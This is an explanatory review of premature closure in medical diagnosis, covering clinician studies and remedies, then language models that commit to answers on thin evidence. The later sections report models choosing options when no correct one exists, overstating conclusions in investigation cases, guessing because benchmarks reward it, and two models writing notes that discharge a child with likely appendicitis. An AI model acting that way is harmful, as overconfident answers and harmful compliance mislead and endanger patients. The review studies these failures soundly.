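In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012) gave pathologists time to study the relevant diseases, to reduce errors caused by gaps in knowledge. Software then followed the pathologists' reasoning as they diagnosed images of tissue, and detected biases by applying fixed rules instead of relying on a reviewer's judgment. It found at least one bias in about half of the errors.

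One rule, which resembled a definition of premature closure, flagged pathologists who proposed a diagnosis, recorded no further findings and closed the case, but only if their answer was wrong or incomplete. It therefore could not measure how often the same behaviour led to the right answer. For anchoring, the researchers counted both outcomes and found that pathologists used an early hypothesis appropriately at least as often as it misled them.

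On the other side of the dispute, Mamede and colleagues measured knowledge directly. They first showed 62 residents in Rotterdam cases with suggested diagnoses, then asked them to diagnose new ones. Four of the new cases resembled diseases the residents had just seen but were something else. Availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes easily to mind, should have drawn the residents towards the earlier diseases. Finally, the residents had two seconds at a time to decide whether a finding belonged to a disease.

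The half of the doctors who did better on distinguishing findings gave the earlier disease as the answer in an average of 0.35 cases out of four, compared with 0.97 for the other half. The two groups had similar experience and took about the same time, so more careful deliberation probably doesn't explain the difference. Both groups spent slightly longer on cases that resembled earlier ones, whereas the students in Al Essa's experiment read faster when an early detail misled them.

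Residents who know more might differ from their colleagues in other ways. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 91 residents in Brazil to study diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The residents compared similar diseases, listed the findings that told them apart and checked their answers against those of experts. A week later, the researchers primed each resident with a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or hepatitis, then presented new cases that looked similar but had other causes.

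Residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on the cases that resembled the priming case, while residents who had studied the other set scored 0.24. Both groups had practised the same method of careful comparison, so a general improvement in reasoning can't easily explain the gap. The groups' scores did not differ significantly when the priming case had been unrelated. Knowledge of the diseases therefore seems to have protected residents from a bias rather than raised their scores on all cases.

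The experiment was small and used written cases, but its design makes it better evidence about causes than either side's reviews of past errors. It also suggests that bias and missing knowledge are compatible explanations, since a misleading cue can bring the wrong disease to mind, and a doctor who knows the distinguishing findings is better able to reject that diagnosis.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. Suppose a doctor could describe coeliac disease in a medical school exam but doesn't think of it when a patient has chronic diarrhoea. Croskerry and Campbell would blame bias, because the doctor had the knowledge and failed to apply it. Mamede and colleagues would suspect that the doctor's knowledge was weak, because they count how readily a doctor connects a disease with its findings as part of knowledge.

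In an earlier paper, *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, Mamede, Splinter and colleagues say that doctors' reasoning can be flawed even when they know enough to solve the problem, so bias is a possible cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, concludes that bias and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree. That seems fair for now, though no study has measured how much each contributes in a representative sample of cases.

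Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, question whether all biases are faults. A doctor who recognises a textbook case of appendicitis and acts at once may save the patient's life, and radiologists depend on familiar patterns to get through their work. On this view, a shortcut can be reliable in one setting and dangerous in another, so researchers can't judge it from studies that collect only errors. They also need to know how often it leads to the right answer in each setting.

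### Confidence and accuracy

Al Essa and colleagues think doctors stop considering other diagnoses because they are confident in an early idea. That would do little harm if their confidence fell whenever they were likely to be wrong. A 2013 experiment tested whether it did by having 118 general internists in the United States each diagnose two easier and two harder written cases. They received the information about each case in four stages, and at each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

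| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 out of 10 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 out of 10 |

The doctors were about a tenth as accurate on the harder cases as on the easier ones, but only about a ninth less confident. A confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 may not mean that a doctor saw a 64% chance of being right, so the exact size of the overconfidence is uncertain. Even so, the ratings were a poor guide to which cases the doctors were likely to get wrong. Four cases are too few to show how well doctors judge their accuracy in general, and the two harder cases may have been unusually deceptive.

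The residents in Staal's eye-tracking experiment were no better at telling when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 67% both when they received a correct suggestion and got the case right and when they received a wrong suggestion and got it wrong.

The more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests. This makes sense if they trusted their estimates, because someone who is almost sure of a diagnosis expects to learn little from another test. In three experiments reported in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, doctors who were more certain at the start also requested less information, interpreted what they received with more bias, and changed their diagnosis less often when new findings did not fit it.

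## Which remedies for premature closure have worked in medicine?

Doctors are often as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, so a remedy can't rely on them feeling doubt. Researchers have tried training doctors to resist their biases, telling them to slow down, giving them checklists and having them write out the evidence for each diagnosis. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, caution that most of this research consists of small single-centre studies of students or residents. Few of the studies involved real patients.

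### Cognitive forcing strategies

A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that a doctor follows to avoid a predictable mistake. One such rule is to always look for a second fracture after finding one on a hand X-ray. Pat Croskerry's original proposal, *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), argues that doctors can develop these rules by learning to monitor their own thinking.

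The idea comes from engineering. Some cash machines release the money only after the customer has taken back the card, so nobody can take the money and forget the card. A doctor's rule is weaker because a busy doctor can skip it. The doctor also has to notice that the rule applies, and people are mostly unaware of their biases while making a decision. Croskerry (2013) acknowledges that many of the obstacles to changing how doctors think are themselves biases.

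*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) was the first experimental test of the training. During a four-week placement in emergency medicine, 145 medical students had the training and 46 did not. All then diagnosed cases on a computer. Two cases had more than one correct diagnosis, to catch students who stopped at the first, and two had an uncommon diagnosis that students might overlook in favour of a familiar one. Another two tested whether the training made students search for things that weren't there. The trained students made no fewer errors than the untrained ones.

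Hartigan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which some mental health professionals learned about common errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children and how to avoid them. They then diagnosed written cases more accurately than those without the training. Because the training covered only one disorder, it may have worked partly by teaching them about that disorder.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tried a simpler tool called SLOW. The name reminds doctors to slow down, and its letters prompt them to ask whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. They randomly assigned medical students and doctors, recruited online, to solve ten short cases with or without the tool. Each case was meant to trigger a particular bias. The SLOW group had to complete an on-screen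 checklist before moving on.

The analysis covered 76 people. Those with the tool got an average of 2.8 cases right, and those without it got 3.1. The tool also did not slow people down by a statistically significant amount. They took about 25 minutes with it and 23 without. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some people just clicked through the prompts.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers calculated that they needed about 168 people and recruited 300, but about three-quarters gave up or gave unusable answers. (The published counts don't add up, since excluding 244 people from 300 would leave 56.) The 95% confidence interval for the tool's effect ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases out of ten to 0.45 more, so a gain of one whole case is unlikely, provided the people who finished were similar to those who quit.

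### Liking a remedy and benefiting from it

O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 students and doctors, 15 of whom used SLOW, to think aloud as they worked through the cases. The SLOW users liked the tool and felt it made them more accurate and thoughtful. They changed their minds slightly more often than people without it, though still rarely. Some reconsidered a wrong answer and made a safer plan for the patient without reaching the right diagnosis. The trial would have missed that benefit because it counted only correct answers. But O'Sullivan and Schofield warn that their confirmation bias could lead them to explain away the trial's result.

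Courses on bias have produced a similar mismatch between doctors' self-ratings and their performance. After a workshop described by Hartigan and colleagues, emergency physicians rated themselves better at identifying and correcting for biases. Other researchers ran a workshop for family medicine residents and followed them into clinic visits with real patients, where the residents were no better at recognising when they were at risk of bias. A doctor's own report that a remedy helped is therefore weak evidence, especially because people usually can't tell which of their biases they have escaped.

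### Slowing down

The case for slowing down rests on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Experienced doctors recognise most illnesses quickly. The theory's supporters argue that many errors happen when doctors trust that recognition too much, and if they are right, taking more time should help.

Slowing down hasn't made doctors more accurate in trials. Hartigan and colleagues report that when Norman encouraged residents to slow down, they spent longer on the cases but were no more accurate. In another trial, emergency physicians and residents did no better when they had plenty of time and nobody interrupted them.

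A likely reason is that a doctor who does not think of the right disease in one minute may not think of it in five. Deliberate thinking also has faults. Hartigan and colleagues note that a doctor reasoning carefully from probabilities will still mistake rare diseases for similar common ones, and may abandon a sound judgement to defer to somebody senior.

### General checklists

Pilots and surgical teams use checklists to avoid missing steps. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, cite an international project in which a 19-item list for operating theatres halved deaths from surgery. They proposed something similar for diagnosis. Under their general checklist, which applies to any patient, doctors take the patient's history themselves, perform a purposeful examination, generate hypotheses and use tests to distinguish them, pause to reflect, and make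 a plan that includes follow-up, while acknowledging uncertainty.

During the pause, doctors ask why the illness can't be something else. They may also imagine that the diagnosis has turned out to be wrong and ask what they missed. Ely and colleagues suggest writing "not yet diagnosed" in the record when the evidence is thin, because doctors often stop thinking about a case once it has a label. Doing so might have helped the man whose provisional diagnosis of vasculitis became a settled one in his chart.

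Ely and colleagues recognised that the comparison with aviation is loose. A co-pilot can see whether somebody has released a lock, but nobody can see whether a doctor has really considered another disease. Teams usually read checklists aloud, whereas diagnosis is mostly silent and solitary. Diagnosis may also take months, with no obvious moment to stop and check like the one a surgeon has just before the first cut.

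General checklists have mostly had disappointing results in trials. *Content-Specific Checklists*, a summary of trials from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes a 2013 experiment by Shimizu and colleagues. Medical students diagnosed cases by intuition, with a general checklist against bias, or with a list of possible diagnoses. The general checklist made no significant difference, but the list of diagnoses improved accuracy, particularly in difficult cases.

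### Lists of candidate diagnoses

A list of possible diagnoses should help doctors who would recognise the right one but don't think of it. Ely and colleagues wrote lists for 46 common complaints and marked the diagnoses that doctors often miss or must not miss. In one case, a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease was still short of breath after treatment for a flare-up. Her doctors went through the list for breathlessness, ordered a blood test they had not planned, and found clots in her lungs. But Ely and colleagues add that many other checks against the lists changed nothing, and many led to further tests that came back negative.

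In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the correct diagnosis is missing from a checklist. They randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to different instructions for diagnosing six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students could order any of 30 tests for each patient.

The control group gave only a final diagnosis. The prompt group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same with a printed list of 17 diagnoses, which included the right answer for three of the six patients. The researchers told these students that the list might be incomplete.

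| Help given | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Final diagnosis correct | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not recorded | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Prompt and a list with the right answer | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Prompt and a list without the right answer | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

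The prompt alone made no significant difference. Students who got it listed about four diagnoses per patient, roughly as many as students in earlier studies listed without a prompt. A list that included the correct diagnosis greatly improved accuracy, although students given it ordered about as many tests as the others, and the tests were about as relevant. The list seems to have helped by reminding students of a diagnosis rather than by making them investigate more.

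When the list omitted the right diagnosis, accuracy was slightly lower than with no help, although the difference could be due to chance. These students wrote down the right diagnosis almost as often as the prompt group, so most had thought of it anyway, but they chose it less often. They may have given too much weight to the listed diagnoses, as people did with the pruned fault trees.

Both kinds of list made students significantly more confident than the control group. When the list lacked the right answer, students were more confident but no more accurate, and confident doctors tend to look for less additional evidence. Kämmer and colleagues found no significant change in how well students' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, but six cases per student is too few to measure this well.

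If we take the averages at face value, the list raised accuracy by 26 percentage points when it contained the answer and lowered it by 6 when it did not, so it would improve accuracy overall if it contained the answer more than about a fifth of the time. Ely and colleagues aimed for lists that would cover at least 99% of patients with a given complaint. A good hospital list should therefore easily exceed a fifth, but a researcher investigating something new can't count on a list containing the answer that often.

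Checklists have done less well in ordinary practice. In a 2015 trial summarized by AHRQ, Ely and Graber gave primary care physicians differential diagnosis checklists and found no significant difference from the control group. AHRQ also notes that people in experiments have to use the checklist on every case, whereas working doctors use it inconsistently. Checklists take time and can lead doctors to order more laboratory tests and scans.

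Other checklists list specific things to look for rather than diagnoses. One for reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) cut cardiology trainees' average number of errors from 1.04 to 0.39. Another raised the share of abnormalities that students detected on chest X-rays from 42% to 50%. A checklist for examining the heart improved residents' accuracy from 46% to 51% when they could get more information while using it, but not when they could only recheck their conclusion against the evidence they remembered.

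### Structured reflection

Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues developed a procedure called deliberate reflection, in which doctors compare diagnoses in writing. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the steps. Doctors read the case and give an initial diagnosis. They list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected if it were right but are absent. Then they think of alternative diagnoses, make the same lists for each, and decide which diagnosis is most likely.

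The doctors of the man with the brain tumour could have made a table like this after his follow-up scans.

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasculitis | First biopsy; symptoms improved on steroids | Masses growing despite treatment | Shrinking masses |
| Brain tumour | Appearance of the first scans; growing masses; symptoms improved on steroids | First biopsy showed vasculitis | Tumour cells in the first biopsy |

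The improvement on steroids appears in both rows, which makes it easy to see that it is weak evidence. The last column is useful because people often overlook things that did not happen, and because it shows what to check next, in this case with another biopsy.

Reflection has the best results of any of these remedies. In *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) pooled trials of guided reflection and found an average effect size of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who reflects does better than about 65% of those who don't.

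Whether reflection helps depends on the clinician's experience and the type of case. In one of Mamede's experiments that Hartigan and colleagues describe, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but medical students less accurate. In another, reflection helped residents overcome availability bias. Kämmer and colleagues note that reflection tends not to help with common, straightforward cases, presumably because first impressions of them are usually right.

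*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested a short and a long version of guided reflection on difficult cases. Students who used either version were no more accurate than students who gave their first impressions. The researchers suggest that novices may reason analytically from the start, so the first-impression group may already have been doing something like reflection.

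Students may also know too little to benefit from reflection. A student can't write down that an expected finding is absent without knowing that the disease usually produces it. Hartigan and colleagues likewise suspect that reflection works only for people with enough background knowledge, which would explain why residents have gained more from it than students.

They also suggest that reflection may have helped residents simply by giving them more time. The trials of slowing down make this less likely, since extra time alone did little. So does another experiment in their review, in which students who had to reflect on and revise their first diagnoses gained very little. A general request to think again seems to help much less than a table to fill in, although the students' limited knowledge could also explain their small gain.

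### Time-outs triggered by events

Filling in a table for every patient would take too long, and a doctor's confidence is a poor guide to which patients need one. Ely and colleagues suggest that doctors take a diagnostic time-out, in which they stop and reconsider the diagnosis, whenever they see a red flag. Their proposed red flags include a patient not responding to the first treatment, a second visit to the emergency department with the same problem, and symptoms that doctors often misdiagnose.

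A failed treatment is a particularly good trigger for reassessment because it is also evidence that the diagnosis may be wrong. Some tumours of the airway cause wheezing and breathlessness that doctors mistake for asthma. Hazboun, Ayasa and colleagues (2026) say in *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* that patients in specialist centres had waited about a year on average before referral. Doctors also sometimes treat Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer, as tuberculosis without any laboratory evidence for that diagnosis. Hazboun and colleagues recommend a structured reassessment whenever treatment has an unexpected result. This seems sensible, but they offer it as practical advice and cite no trial of it.

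A time-out taken only after treatment fails can also come late if the wrong treatment relieves the symptoms for a while, as it did for the man with the brain tumour.

The one direct test of a triggered time-out was too small to show much. In *Diagnostic Reboot*, Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021) asked senior residents to use a reassessment tool when a patient's diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. In six months the residents identified only 32 such patients, seven of them while the tool was in use. Doctors ruled out the leading diagnosis in three of those seven cases (43%) and in 13 of the other 25 (52%). The trigger also depended on residents recognising their own uncertainty, so it would not have caught a confident mistake.

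Automatic triggers avoid that problem, and there is better evidence for them. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 26 studies with real patients, nine of them randomised trials. In one of these trials, software searched medical records for test results that suggested cancer but nobody seemed to have followed up. Alerting clinicians to these results shortened the time to further investigation and increased the share of patients who received it.

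An alert works only if somebody acts on it. Another study in the same review found that automatic notification of abnormal laboratory results did not guarantee timely follow-up. In a trial of messages about possible cancers, the researchers sent emails, then telephoned, and finally told the clinical director if nobody had responded. This escalation was useful but not fail-safe.

These systems mainly catch results that doctors have overlooked, rather than results they have seen and explained away. Scheduled re-examination comes closer to addressing premature closure. At a hospital for injured children, a trauma surgery physician re-examined every admitted patient daily, starting within 24 hours of the first assessment. Delays in diagnosing injuries fell significantly after the hospital set up a specialist trauma team that worked this way. Patients were not randomly assigned, and the team changed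 other things too, so the daily examinations may not account for the whole improvement.

### Comparing the remedies

The broadest comparison is a meta-analysis of 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 students and medical professionals, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022). The results varied widely until the researchers removed three studies that had trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. The other 26 gave an average effect size of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), which would put the average person using a tool ahead of about 58% of people without one.

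This is smaller than the 0.38 that Prakash and colleagues found for reflection, but the two analyses pooled different studies, so the gap does not prove that reflection is better. The analysis by Staal and colleagues can't rank the remedies, because they found no significant differences between subgroups and could not identify anything that made a tool work better.

The evidence that some kinds of remedy work better than others comes mainly from experiments that compared them directly. In Shimizu's and Kämmer's experiments, for example, supplying the right content helped and general prompts did not. But supplying content does not always help. A 2019 experiment with residents and cardiology trainees found no overall difference in reading electrocardiograms between a checklist of specific findings, a checklist against bias and no checklist.

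*The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman et al., 2016) also concludes that helping doctors to reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits, unlike teaching them about biases. Zwaan, in *Diagnostic reasoning and diagnostic error*, agrees that general warnings about bias and general checklists have little or no effect. She cites a study of 1,410 physicians in which patients of those who scored in the top third on diagnostic knowledge had 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 visits than patients of those in the bottom third. Physicians who score well may differ in other ways, so better knowledge might not account for the whole difference.

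Remedies that only urge doctors to be careful don't change which diagnoses they consider or how they see the evidence. A good list of possible diagnoses can add one they had forgotten. Structured reflection makes them check each diagnosis against the same findings, so they are more likely to notice when a finding they relied on fits other diagnoses equally well. If the right diagnosis isn't on any list, doctors can discover that none of the listed ones fits only by writing down what findings each predicts and checking which are missing.

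## Do language models know when evidence is too thin, and can they be taught?

Some of Kämmer's students had to work from a list that lacked the right diagnosis. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave language models a harsher version of this problem. They deleted the correct option from half of 990 multiple-choice questions drawn from MedQA (based on US medical licensing exams) and AfriMed-QA (from medical schools across Africa). They told the models they could choose an option or abstain, but not that some questions had no correct option.

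The five models tested chose an option on about 70% of the questions that had no right answer. A prompt telling them to abstain unless they were highly confident cut this to about 48%.

The researchers also tested the models on open-ended questions, using 861 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria written by doctors, and 191 queries that doctors had designed to provoke unsafe answers. AI judges decided whether the model committed to an answer when it should have asked for more information, admitted uncertainty, sent the patient for urgent care or refused. On average, the models failed in this way on 30% of the HealthBench conversations and 78% of the queries designed to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives each model's failure rate before and after the cautionary prompt.

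| Model | MedQA, right option missing | HealthBench questions | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The models did worst on HealthBench questions that lacked important details but looked harmless. They failed on 81% of these, compared with 19% of the questions that lacked details but described a possible emergency. Handler and colleagues suggest that training makes models better at spotting signs of danger than at noticing missing information.

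The scoring could also explain part of the gap. The judges failed a model on a harmless-looking case if it answered without asking for clarification, but on an urgent case only if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital would pass the urgent cases without detecting the missing information.

### What a missing option measures

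Handler and colleagues call all these failures premature closure, which they define as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". This is broader than accepting an explanation and no longer considering alternatives. A model that picks a wrong option may have accepted it, or it may have judged every option unlikely and picked the least bad one, as a student would in an exam where questions normally have an answer. The models also couldn't order tests or ask for more patient history, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped looking for evidence too soon.

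Removing an option from the exam does test whether a model allows for an answer that isn't on the list. The pruned fault trees tested something similar, and even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to "all other problems" on them. No doctors took the altered exam, so we don't know whether they would have done better than the models.

The cautionary prompt helps show how much of the failure was weak abstention. It made Grok 3 much more cautious but less accurate on intact questions. The other four models abstained about 18 percentage points more often when the right option was missing, while their accuracy on intact questions fell by only 1 point. This suggests that they could already partly distinguish the faulty questions but often did not abstain until prompted to.

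The failures that remained after the prompt are harder to classify. A model that chooses a wrong option with 95% confidence is closer to premature closure than one that chooses it with 30% confidence. Handler and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every answer, but their failure rate counts only whether the model chose an option.

Some of the open-ended failures don't fit the narrower definition. When a patient described recurring hand tremors, Grok 3 listed many possible causes, gave some interim advice and recommended seeing a doctor. It should perhaps have asked more questions first, but it had considered alternatives. In another case, a user described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed this dangerous instruction, sometimes while naming appendicitis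 as the leading diagnosis.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of thin evidence more cleanly. One question asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and the model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The correct answer is no if the list is the conference's full index, but unknown if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search. For the main experiment, the researchers built 2,500 pairs of examples in which the question and the observed facts stayed the same and only the coverage of the evidence changed.

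Models from three families often treated a partial record as complete, especially when the text only implied that it was partial. Prompting did not reliably help and tended to replace unjustified "no" answers with unjustified "unknown" answers. The small loss of accuracy that Handler and colleagues found may therefore not be typical of other tasks.

### Good final diagnoses, poor early lists

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) presented 29 published cases in stages to 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. At successive stages, the models had to give a differential diagnosis, choose tests, name a final diagnosis and plan treatment.

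*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. Their failure rates often exceeded 80% on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors preserve uncertainty and refine their lists, whereas language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

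The failure rate can't support that conclusion, because a model got full credit only if it included every correct diagnosis and no incorrect ones. A model failed if it listed five of six correct diagnoses, or all six plus an incorrect one. In the paper's regression of accuracy on question type, models scored only about 21 percentage points lower on the differential questions than on the final diagnoses, which suggests that they got much of most lists right.

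The models' accurate final diagnoses are also evidence against premature closure, because models that settled on the wrong disease at the start and stopped considering others should have got the final diagnosis wrong more often. This evidence is weak too, since the later stages may have made the answer obvious. The researchers also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and did not compare the models with doctors.

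An earlier test, described in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025), is closer to measuring fixation. It used clinical cases designed to resemble familiar patterns that lead to the wrong answer. The models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, did worse than physicians and were overconfident.

### Why guessing pays

One explanation for these results is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.

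OpenAI's summary of this work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The table shows what each model would score per 100 questions under three grading schemes, and what a model that always says "I don't know" would score.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 | 0 |
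| Wrong | 75 | 26 | 0 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 | 100 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −201 | −56 | 0 |

o4-mini scores higher under ordinary grading, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. With a penalty of one point, both models would have scored higher by answering no questions.

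A penalty also changes the best policy for each question. Suppose that a model has probability *p* of being right and that a wrong answer costs *L* points. Then:

expected score for answering = p − L × (1 − p)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The two-thirds threshold in the earlier safety-test example comes from the same formula, with a penalty of 2.

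A model can follow this policy only if it can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. Models may have this ability and then lose it during training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less well calibrated after later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

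Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers helps, but not enough. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

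The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers differed. On the ordinary test, this check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the check raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a check that made the model more reliable.

This argument proves that guessing is the best policy under ordinary grading, but it doesn't prove that grading causes any particular model to guess. The most direct evidence about the cause comes from training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only on whether its answer is right often worsens its calibration. The paper also trained models to state their confidence, and added a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome.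 A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and the same answer given with 30% confidence loses 0.09. Models trained this way became more accurate and better calibrated.

### Newer models on factual questions

The best newer models are much better at declining to guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise abstention. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 out of 100 on the updated version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The update removed questions that had become too easy, so easier questions don't explain the gain.

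Leading models still vary widely in caution. When Gemini 4 Argon doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise abstains or answers in part. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong, which is roughly 70% of the questions it doesn't get right.

These questions test recall, and a model that declines to guess a date may still draw too strong a conclusion from the evidence it is given.

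### Investigations that end without a cause

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, directly tested whether language models know when evidence is too thin. They built 731 cases from real investigations and made "cause undetermined" a correct answer to some of them. The cases include accident reports from transport and chemical-safety boards, US aviation accidents, vehicle defects, and server faults at a large internet company.

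The model starts with a short brief, a few items of evidence and an index of the rest, with titles that don't give away the conclusion. It can't run its own experiments, but it can request more items from the file over up to 15 turns. At each turn it writes down its current hypotheses and the next check that would help distinguish them. It finishes by either closing the case with a cause and citations or leaving it open and listing what is missing.

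For the accident and defect cases, the right decision depends on whether the official investigators determined the cause at the level they were pursuing. In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two take-offs and hit trees on the third. A later test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons, so the model should leave the case open. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the loss of power and wrote that its precise cause could not be determined, but still closed the case.

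Bi and colleagues used three tests because a model can do well on any one of them for the wrong reasons.

- *Closure accuracy* averages two rates, how often the model closes cases that should close and how often it leaves open the ones that shouldn't. A model that never closes a case scores only 50.
- *Evidence dependence* shows whether the decision follows the evidence. The researchers removed the items that a correct conclusion rests on, and compared the result with removing the same number of other items. A good investigator should close far fewer cases when the grounds for the conclusion are gone.
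- *Conclusion and gap quality* comes from an AI judge, which checks the final answer for the right cause, overstatement, supporting evidence and alternative explanations. If the model left the case open, the judge also checks whether it named evidence that really was missing.

The second test is needed because a model can score well on the first without reading anything. Most of the aviation and vehicle cases end undetermined, while the accident boards usually find a cause. A rule that closes every board case and leaves every other case open gets a balanced accuracy of 83.0 on the 64 test cases. (These exclude the server faults, for which the only verdict came from another AI model that rarely reached the same verdict again.)

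Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers overstated the evidence. It reached a conclusion in 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. When the grounds for a conclusion were missing, it still reached one in 93% of cases.

The measured rate of overstatement depends heavily on the judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the main judge, found overstatement in 91% of Gemini's answers, while Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 55% of the same answers. The exact figure of 91% therefore means little, but both judges found overstatement in more than half the answers. The count of 17 wrongly closed cases doesn't depend on a judge.

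Bi and colleagues conclude that knowing when to close a case "does not come with capability", but their results for GPT-6 Sol make this doubtful. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that only 5% of GPT-6 Sol's answers overstated, and GPT-6 Sol closed 48 percentage points fewer cases when the grounds were missing. These tests favoured GPT-6 Sol, because its earlier answers to the same cases had helped to define both the grounds and the reference answers. Still, the results suggest that some current models can judge well when to close a case without special training, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't represent them all.

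### Teaching a model when to close a case

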